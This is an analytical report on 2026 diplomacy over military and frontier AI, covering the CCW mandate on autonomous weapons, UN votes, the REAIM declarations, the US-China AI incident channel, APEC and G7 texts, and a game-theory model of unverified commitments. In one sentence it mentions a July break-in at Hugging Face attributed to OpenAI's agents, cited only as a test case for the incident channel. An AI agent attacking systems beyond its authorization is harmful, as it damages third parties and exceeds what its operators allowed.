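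Russia could have let a protocol go ahead and then declined to join it, because CCW protocols bind only the states that consent to them. Its resistance therefore suggests that it worried about the protocol existing at all. Other states could cite a protocol against Russian weapons even if Russia hadn't ratified it, and some of its rules might become customary law over time. In September, Türkiye denied that the elements reflected settled customary law, which shows that at least one government was considering the effect on customary law.

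### How far the account holds up

The news agencies confirm the broad course of events. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, acknowledged that some countries, which he didn't name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The Associated Press report carried by Newsday also has "elaborate" and the 2028 date. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, identifies the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and describes the outcome as weakened by Russian opposition. The Guardian's account, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), quotes the final phrase "to elaborate by consensus".

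None of these reports gives the intermediate drafts, however, and delegates negotiated them behind closed doors. Løvold is the only source for the steps between Thursday and 3:30 on Saturday. They are plausible because other sources confirm the initial proposal and the final result, and because the wording is specific enough that anyone who was in the room could correct it. The claim about Moscow's instructions is weaker, since Løvold attributes it to conversations in the corridors. An analyst could use the sequence of drafts with moderate confidence but should leave out the claim about the instructions.

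Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought" goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In October, Løvold had predicted that the two governments would push for voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and no firm deadline. They clearly got the consensus rule. They only partly succeeded on voluntary measures, because the mandate neither commits to binding rules nor excludes them. They probably failed to avoid a firm deadline, since the work has a fixed two-year term, 2027 to 2028, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

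### 163 votes in New York

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the First Committee voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. It passed by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no.

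The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table lists First Committee and full Assembly results separately, each as votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
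| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Votes in December | An advance to negotiations |

The committee totals have barely changed, even though the request has become steadily more demanding. This is good news for the supporters, because governments that agreed to a report in 2023 could easily have dropped out when the subject became negotiations. The makeup of the opposition has changed more than its size. In 2023 India voted no and the United States voted yes, but in 2026 the United States was among the five opponents and India was not.

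The resolution calls for "an instrument", the same open word that survived in Geneva, so the 163 votes don't show that 163 governments favour a treaty. Halfway through the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Reuters put the number of states supporting binding rules at around 100. Løvold cites a separate tally of 130 countries in favour of a new treaty, but it includes statements made at any time and in any forum. The count of 98 is the most relevant for a prediction about Geneva, although it comes from a campaign and includes states that were only open to negotiating.

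#### Why the majority didn't carry over

The Assembly can only recommend action to the CCW, which has its own members and rules. Four of the five states that voted no in New York are among the CCW's 128 parties (North Korea is the exception). At most 124 CCW parties could therefore have voted yes, so at least 39 of the 163 yes votes came from states with no say in the Geneva decision. Each of the four opponents could block that decision alone.

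The decision rule mattered more than the difference in membership. If the CCW decided by a two-thirds majority of its parties, 86 votes would be enough. The 98 states in the campaign's count would have won comfortably if they had all been parties and voted for negotiations. Under consensus, a single objection could have blocked negotiations even if 127 parties had supported them.

The same thing had happened two years earlier. The First Committee adopted its resolution in November 2024, and the CCW parties held their annual meeting within days. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) described the meeting as ending without notable progress. Russia had pushed it into informal mode, and Varella noted that Russian delegates had tried similar tactics before. Any pressure from large votes has not yet been enough to change Russia's position in Geneva.

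The vote still helped forecast who would resist. The United States, Russia and Israel voted no in October, and Reuters listed the same three as opponents in November. But the five no votes did not include Türkiye, which had opposed a binding instrument in September. Governments that dislike the idea of a treaty can vote for a resolution that doesn't mention one, or abstain, and leave others to block the treaty.

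### A Coruña and the declarations before it

The REAIM summits produce sign-on declarations about the military use of AI. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a short "call to action" that about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. About 60 also endorsed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China.

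The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and revised it in November 2023 as other governments began to join. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, test systems properly, train the people who operate them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The promises are not legally binding, and each state decides how to carry them out. In the revision, the drafters cut a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

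Fewer countries signed at A Coruña, with 35 of the 85 present signing on the day and about ten more later. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), the declaration has 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and training for personnel. It also encourages states to share information about their national oversight, as far as security allows. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

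BTW Media's *US and China Opt Out of Military AI Principles at Global Summit* suggests in passing that the earlier texts drew more signatures because they were less concrete. This may explain some of the 50 countries' refusals, but it doesn't fit the American one very well. The declaration that the United States had written and promoted three years before already included human responsibility, testing and training. The change of government is a more likely explanation, as the Trump administration has rejected other international texts on AI that were fairly mild.

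#### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the reluctance as a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments want military AI used responsibly but fear falling behind their rivals, and he pointed to how fast Russia and China were moving.

In the standard version of the game, two states each choose between restraint and racing. Suppose each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. If the states promise restraint and the penalty for breaking that promise is above 2, restraint becomes the better choice in both cases. The penalty for breaking a non-binding declaration with no checks is close to zero, so signing one should not change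 what either state does.

Taken literally, the dilemma explains why states don't hold back, but not why they don't sign. A government that intended to race could sign a text that didn't constrain it, gain the good publicity, and race anyway. So the governments that didn't sign either expected their signatures to constrain them a little, through their own military lawyers or public criticism, or had another reason. Delegates told Capacity that one possible reason was uncertainty about the future of the transatlantic alliance. Some allies may not have wanted to sign something that Washington had turned down.

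The Seoul blueprint also fits the minister's explanation poorly. The United States endorsed it although China did not, which a government mainly worried about being the only one to restrain itself should not have done. The United States may have believed in 2024 that the blueprint would not constrain it, but the same should then have been true of the A Coruña text. The minister's own government signed, so the explanation is a Dutch interpretation of other countries' motives.

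### Sorting the objections

The table sorts the recorded refusals by objection type. Some governments appear twice because they objected to different things at different stages.

| Who refused, and where | What they refused | Objection type | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Geneva mandate | Negotiations, and "prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal form and substance | Good on negotiations; one advocate's account on the second phrase |
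| United States, Geneva mandate | Binding rules; it preferred voluntary norms | Legal form | Good, from several reports |
| United States and Russia, September report | Predictability, reliability, ethics, human review of targets | Substance | Fair; one newspaper with documents |
| Türkiye, September report | Any step towards a binding instrument; sharing code or data | Legal form and checking | Very good; its own statement |
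| Israel, Geneva mandate | Binding rules | Probably legal form | Thin; no explanation |
| United States and China, A Coruña | The whole declaration | Unknown; perhaps absence of a rival | Poor |

States object most often to a text's legal form. Jurist reports that Russia also argued that existing humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how wars are fought, already governs these weapons. If Russia means this, it could in principle accept a text that only restated that law. Friday's draft came close to that, with its promise to "specify" and "codify", and Russia still refused to negotiate. Either the legal argument was not its main reason, or it didn't trust the other states to stop at restating the law.

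The American objection to a binding treaty also doesn't seem to fully explain the country's position. The September report wasn't binding, yet the United States helped remove safeguards from it. If it objected only to treaties, it could have left the safeguards in. But everybody knew that the treaty's supporters planned to base negotiations on the report, so American lawyers may have treated it as a first draft of a treaty. The best evidence would be how the United States reacted if another state proposed human review of targets in a text that plainly couldn't become law.

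None of the opponents objected to the forum. Türkiye explicitly preferred the CCW, and a consensus body suits any government that wants to keep its veto. Objections to the forum came from the other side. Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW, and Løvold concluded in November that states serious about rules would have to seek them elsewhere.

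### An empty result, or a way to keep the military powers in the room

Campaigners regard the Geneva outcome as empty. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The mandate doesn't specify what the instrument will prohibit or whether it will be binding, and the consensus rule lets Russia block the experts in 2028 just as it blocked the conference in 2026. The Red Cross, which is usually careful in its public criticism of governments, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

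Diplomats closer to the process were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Thöni expected the experts to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, which is nearly a definition of the "prohibitions and restrictions" deleted at 3:30. This was the president's personal view and binds no delegation, but it shows that deleting a phrase from a mandate doesn't keep the subject out of the talks.

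Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The result is a clear retreat from Schialer's October draft but an advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts had to formulate "elements of an instrument" then and have to elaborate the instrument itself now. Campaigners measure the result against what a majority wanted, and the Swiss hosts measure it against what the parties had agreed before. Neither baseline is wrong, but an analyst who wants to know what the objectors will accept should use the 2023 mandate, because it shows that Russia and the United States moved only one small step in three years, with no commitment about where it leads.

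The case for keeping the military powers in the negotiations depends on what they do there. A treaty without the states that make the most advanced weapons would have little direct effect on those weapons, and the CCW is the only forum in which Russia, the United States and Israel are currently discussing a text with most of the supporters. But at the September session, the same governments removed safeguards that more than 70 states had been ready to negotiate on. If they do this again in 2027 and 2028, the CCW will have produced a weaker text than the supporters could have written alone.

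Governments that lost patience with consensus in the CCW negotiated the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside it, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The new mandate makes that route harder for two years, because hesitant governments, including several of the 98 that were merely open to a binding instrument, can answer any proposal for separate talks by pointing out that the experts in Geneva haven't finished.

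## What the objecting states accepted elsewhere

In September 2026, Michael Kratsios spoke at the UN Security Council against new international bodies for AI. Two days later, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and open a channel for AI incidents. An analyst who knew only the speech would probably have predicted that Washington would refuse both. A refusal is much more useful as evidence when analysts compare it with what the same government accepted elsewhere, preferably at about the same time.

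### The September understanding, line by line

The understanding came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, and China's State Council published its own account on Saturday. The table uses the AI passages from both, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

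| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | The same, related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
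| The channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that the two sides almost certainly negotiated them together. Most of the differences are therefore probably deliberate, although a translator could have turned "by" into "in".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing either never agreed to this or didn't feel bound by it the next day. For now the two terms mean the same thing, because Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI". But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to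 keep quiet about an incident could later argue that the system involved was too ordinary to count.

The dates could also cause problems. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. A meeting in the last week of November would satisfy the Chinese text, but would satisfy the American one only if "by" were read loosely. Both texts mention the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. That may be the talks Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

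### What neither side specified

Neither passage settles:

- what counts as an incident, and whether near misses or failures inside private companies do
- which office in each capital sends and answers the messages
- how soon a government has to notify the other, and what it has to disclose
- when the channel has to be working.

Before the summit, Bessent's US team proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That trigger was loose, but the published wording has none. China may have objected to it, or the negotiators may have left it for later.

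The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the gap matters. If the channel had existed then, the US government could have treated the attack by OpenAI's agents as a threat to national security and told Beijing within hours, or treated it as a crime by one company's software against another company and told Beijing nothing. Either response would fit the text. The date of the next exchange is almost the only promise in the text that an outsider could see a government break, and the two versions differ on that date.

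Besides the AI channel, China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with a military AI system could fall under the memorandum, the AI channel, both or neither.

### What each side had to reconcile

In a post that Stan quotes, Kratsios wrote that the United States is committed to "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but rejects "a globalist scheme of control". On this account, Washington will discuss dangerous AI with other governments as long as nobody gains authority over the United States. The September understanding fits this position because it leaves every decision with national governments.

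At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a journalist asked whether China was changing its position. The journalist said China had wanted broad multilateral rules, while the United States had wanted something narrow, limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties, and the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), an Anadolu report in The Express Tribune, makes Beijing sound keener on that dialogue than Sputnik's account does.

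Seven weeks later, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, was still criticising "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, China News Service reported. She was answering a question about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. A two-member channel is also a small group, so China probably objects to groups that exclude it rather than to small groups in general. If so, drafters need not read China's statements about the UN as ruling out agreements made elsewhere.

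### What followed at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, when China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to the Reuters report in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

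This would go further than September, when the two sides promised only to exchange views. The United States has some experience to share. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to Brookings. The order doesn't directly mention testing, but a government centre has separate agreements with five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and three of those agreements are specifically for evaluating models before deployment. So Bessent was offering to discuss something the administration already does at home, without promising to make it compulsory.

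Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The reports from Shenzhen don't describe a formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two governments kept to either version of the November date.

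Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan may or may not include AI.

At Shenzhen, Trump again supported cooperation with China and rejected global rules, as he had in September. Because he repeated this combination eight weeks later, in front of a different audience, it is less likely to have been an accident of one negotiation. He also maintained it despite considerable rivalry with China. Zhu (2026) notes in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* that, just before the trip, the administration had moved ahead with a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. China did not publicly suspend the dialogue in response, which may mean that both sides value it or that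 neither thinks it important enough to use as leverage.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The September understanding came after a related statement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is a single sentence with no procedure attached, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

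The United States, Britain and France voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. But they had all promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, in a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference, so their votes don't show that they want machines to make those decisions. China had accepted the principle of human control in Lima and was not among the nine states that voted against the resolution.

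It is less clear whether the 2024 statement still stands. For China it presumably does, since the leader who made it is still in power. It stopped being evidence of the American position when the US government changed, and later events have only partly restored its value as evidence. On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

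This is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers all military decisions that use AI, not only nuclear ones. It is weaker because its standard is involvement rather than control, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds without reading them is still involved. The claim also comes from one official in a television interview.

An obvious place to put it in writing was the joint declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin had issued the day before. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the last of its four points, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI or human control. Russia may have opposed including it, since it had also voted against the resolution on nuclear command,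 or nobody may have proposed it for such a short text.

Bessent's remark also bears on the autonomous weapons talks. In early September, American diplomats reportedly helped delete human review of AI-selected targets from the experts' report in Geneva. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, his government accepted a looser form of the same idea eleven weeks later, in a setting where it could not become the basis for a treaty. That makes it somewhat more likely that the Americans in Geneva were worried about the legal form and not the safeguard itself. The evidence is limited, though, because "involved" is such a weak word.

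### The APEC texts of 2026

APEC is useful for this comparison because the United States, China and Russia can each block its texts. In July, its members issued a statement on AI at a forum in Chengdu. The Chinese text in 光明网's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) encourages AI development that puts safety first, although the Chinese word for "safety" can also mean "security". It also praises market-oriented policies.

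The members also encouraged support for open-source models, provided that developers build in strong safeguards and respect security, data protection and intellectual property. The Chengdu statement suggests that the United States can accept favourable language about open models with the right conditions attached. Its complaint about favoured technologies in the Russian draft at the UN was therefore probably more about the draft's wording or sponsor than its subject.

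The leaders' texts in November were vaguer. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reports that China had been seeking support for a statement that paired safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that on 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, announced an "important consensus" on AI. Two days later, the leaders adopted the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026), whose title does not mention AI. The statement may or may not derive from the Chinese proposal.

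The leaders did much the same in their main declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook. Its two paragraphs on innovation use the phrase "digital and emerging technologies" nine times and mention AI only in the name of an existing programme, the APEC AI Initiative (APEC, 2026). An analyst would normally read this as a weakening of the July statement. Another possible explanation is that the two largest members no longer agreed by November on what to call the technology, and the phrase avoided an argument. Drafts from October would show which explanation is right.

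The leaders encouraged members to address risks including data breaches, online scams and the "deliberate misuse" of these technologies for malicious purposes. In September, Xi had used nearly the same phrase when he asked Trump to join him in guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". The United States, China and Russia have therefore all accepted in writing in 2026 that misuse by people is a danger. The two paragraphs do not mention systems that escape human control.

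### The G7 at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, on 15–17 June and adopted nine declarations. The one most relevant to AI is about children online. According to Brookings, the leaders committed to safety by design, AI systems suited to the user's age, and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also backed moving from isolated national regulations towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies.

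That last commitment is surprising from a US government that rejects global standards. The administration may have been able to accept it because the framework would cover only a few friendly countries and one kind of harm, harm to children, which no American politician wants to be seen defending. The State Department had seen value in coordinating on "real-world harms," and harm to children is among the clearest examples.

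The leaders said less about the most capable models. The May meeting of the G7's digital ministers had coincided with an update to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers of advanced AI voluntarily publish how they manage risks. The leaders' June texts don't mention the process. One of the seven governments may have wanted it out, or the French hosts may have preferred other subjects, but we can't tell which from the omission. According to Brookings, the leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents, three months before Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel.

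### Refusals and acceptances side by side

The table compares what these states accepted with the refusals recorded earlier. It omits minor texts. The confidence rating applies to the interpretation of the objection, not to whether the event took place.

| Who | What it refused | Objection type | What it accepted | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Paris declaration, the UN panel's members, binding rules on autonomous weapons, the A Coruña declaration | Forum, where the forum is global; legal form on weapons | The New Delhi Declaration, the channel and dialogue with China, the G7 text on children, the APEC texts | High on global forums, moderate on weapons, low on A Coruña |
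| China | The A Coruña declaration; groups it considers exclusive | Forum for the groups; unknown for A Coruña | The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the UN panel, the channel and dialogue, the APEC texts | Moderate |
| Russia | Negotiations on autonomous weapons; the Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI | Legal form and substance | The New Delhi Declaration, the UN panel, a CCW mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, the APEC texts, talks on nuclear risk without AI | High on weapons, low on frontier AI |
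| EU | The Russian draft in the Second Committee | Forum, or possibly the sponsor | The UN panel and Dialogue; the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts; the US-led Pax Silica declaration | Moderate |
| Group of 77 | Nothing as a group; Zambia abstained on the Russian draft over funding | None of the five; the texts offer its members too little | The resolution that created the panel and Dialogue, with its priorities on record | Fair for the group, low for any one member |

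The United States, China and Russia can all accept texts under which governments talk, warn each other or compare what they do, as long as each keeps control of its own decisions. They object when a text would give anyone else a say, whether a UN body, a court interpreting a treaty, or a group they don't belong to. The September channel is the best single piece of evidence for this, because the two governments accepted nearly the same sentences despite disagreeing about the UN, export controls and even the name of the technology.

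Some of the pattern is unavoidable, however, because nearly everything in the fourth column requires little of the states that accepted it, so the refusals are better evidence than the acceptances. The EU and the Group of 77 don't follow the pattern. Both accepted UN bodies, and much of what the group's members want is money and equipment, which a more modest text wouldn't give them. At least five of the group's members, including Argentina and Chile, joined Pax Silica in June.

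The A Coruña declaration fits the pattern above least well. It was non-binding and left each government in charge of its own forces, so the United States and China should both have signed, but neither did. Military secrecy doesn't explain their refusal well, because both had endorsed the first REAIM declaration. Without an explanation of position from either government, a drafter can't assume that they will accept a text on military AI just because it demands little.

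## Which commitments can hold with little inspection

A government may readily accept a commitment and later break it. The United States, China and Russia all object to texts that would give an outside body a say, so most of what they might accept on AI would have no inspectors. Each would comply only while doing so served its interests. Game theory gives a rough condition for when compliance serves a government's interests, and arms control provides four well-documented cases for checking that condition.

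### When keeping a promise pays

In the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister used to explain the missing signatures at A Coruña, two states choose once between restraint and racing. Suppose instead that they face the choice every year, with no fixed end. Four quantities then matter:

- *b* is what a state gains per period when both sides comply, compared with having no agreement.
- *g* is the extra it gains per period by secretly breaching while the other side complies.
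- *p* is the chance per period that the other side discovers the breach. Discovery ends cooperation for good, and both states get nothing from then on.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight a state puts on the next period. At 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

A state that always complies gets

b + δb + δ²b + … = b ÷ (1 − δ)

A state that breaches in every period gets b + g now. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it is in the same position a period later. Its total, V, is therefore

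V = b + g + δ(1 − p)V, which gives V = (b + g) ÷ (1 − δ + δp)

Compliance pays when b ÷ (1 − δ) is at least as large as V. Multiplying out and cancelling b(1 − δ) from both sides leaves bδp ≥ g(1 − δ), or

p ≥ g(1 − δ) ÷ (bδ)

The table gives the lowest chance of discovery that makes compliance pay, for a patient government and a less patient one.

| Gain from secret breach | Needed when δ = 0.9 | Needed when δ = 0.7 |
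|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5b | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| g = 2b | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| g = 10b | Impossible (1.11) | Impossible (4.29) |

When g is ten times b, the formula gives a required probability above 1, so even certain discovery would not stop the state from cheating. In the minister's game, mutual restraint was worth 2 more than mutual racing, and racing alone was worth 2 more than mutual restraint, so g equals b. A patient government would then comply if it expected a yearly chance of discovery of about 0.11, well below what an inspection regime would aim for.

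### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that nobody is wrongly accused. If a complying state has a 5% chance each period of a false accusation that ends cooperation, the required p for g = 2b rises from 0.22 to 0.37, because complying no longer guarantees that cooperation will continue. False accusations are a serious problem for AI agreements, since data centres with different purposes can look alike from outside.

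Delayed detection does even more damage. If g = 2b again and every breach is detected, but only after cooperation has continued for another five periods, the cheating state collects 3b in each of six periods. That is worth about 14b today, compared with 10b for complying forever.

The model also returns both sides to zero after discovery, but a state that secretly trained a much stronger AI system would still have it. If that lead is worth half of b in every later period, the required p doubles, and if it is worth b or more, no chance of discovery is high enough.

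The model treats a state as one person with steady preferences, but a new government may value the agreement less, and a ministry or an army may breach it without telling the leader. Other governments may also discover a breach and do nothing. Nobody can measure b and g for a real government, so the condition is more useful for comparing commitments than for predicting whether a state will keep one.

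### Five tests for a candidate

The condition and its omissions suggest five questions to ask about a proposed verification-light commitment:

- Would a state gain little by breaching it secretly?
- Would other governments notice a breach with means they already have, such as satellites, intelligence or the press?
- Is keeping it useful even if the other side cheats? The condition covers only the temptation to cheat, not the harm to a state that complies alone.
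- Can a state reverse it? If not, the threat to stop cooperating is empty.
- Is it cheap to begin, so that a state risks little by going first?

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, give nearly the opposite advice on the last two questions. They conclude from three Cold War cases that a state that wants rivals to respond to a unilateral step should give up something significant and make the step hard to reverse, because rivals dismiss easy gestures as propaganda. The two sets of advice serve different purposes. A step that gives up little and is easy to reverse protects the state that takes it, but for the same reason it doesn't convince others of that state's good faith. Such a step is probably still the better start when a breach would be visible and bring little gain, since the agreement then doesn't depend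 on good faith.

### Ships that bump and missiles that need a warning

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were bumping into each other and aircraft were making low passes over the other side's fleet. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low over the aircraft carrier USS Essex off Norway (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Miscalculation*). The United States had offered talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two sides then reached agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the naval staffs who ran the talks and kept them away from politics.

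Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, crews must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. Each navy issues a notice three to five days before doing anything that could endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. The notice identifies the area but not the reason, so a navy can warn others away from a missile test without disclosing the test. The two navies also report incidents directly to each other and hold a yearly review.

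The agreement is still in force, and Alberque and colleagues count only three missed annual reviews, in 1994, 2004 and 2014. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. When a captain breaks the rules, the other crew sees it, so p is close to 1, and harassing a ship achieves little. But the agreement's survival is weaker evidence that it works than a fall in collisions would be, because two navies could meet every year and still harass each other.

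The missile launch agreement of 1988 has six short articles. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launched from land or a submarine. Washington had proposed such notices in 1982, but Moscow refused to discuss them apart from a larger treaty. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets finally accepted the idea on a Sunday, two days before the signing.

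Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, but said it was still sending launch notices. It also warned Washington before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) confirms that the United States was still sending its own notices. Since New START expired in February 2026, the main evidence of compliance has been that neither side has accused the other of noncompliance. This evidence is thin because the exchanges are confidential.

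A state that failed to give notice of a launch would be worse off. Early-warning satellites would detect the launch anyway, and the other side might mistake it for an attack, as Russian officers did with a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

The same two governments failed when they tried to do more. In 2000 they agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would exchange early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the two sides disagreed over funding, legal liability, taxes and, above all, American missile defences. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail. The comparison is imperfect, since the dispute over missile defence might have caused a modest agreement to fail in those years as well.

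Modest agreements don't always work smoothly either. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, and each complains that the other has failed to announce some launches. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, but India also had hotlines to Pakistan. It did not use them, and acknowledged the launch two days later at a press conference. The American and Chinese officials who run the new AI incident channel may also be tempted not to use it in the first hours after an embarrassing accident.

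China also has no launch notification agreement with the United States. It has objected that notices could compromise its operations and help foreign intelligence, though it warned Washington and others before a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024. Even a day's notice can therefore draw the same objection as inspection, and China could resist an AI notification duty too.

### Cuts that nobody could count

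On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on live television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make that a condition. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and in January 1992 Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each added more.

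Neither side accepted any inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, but says compliance is hard to establish.

Both governments had little reason to cheat because both wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". A Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had made Washington anxious about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, so the United States would have gained from safer storage even without matching promises.

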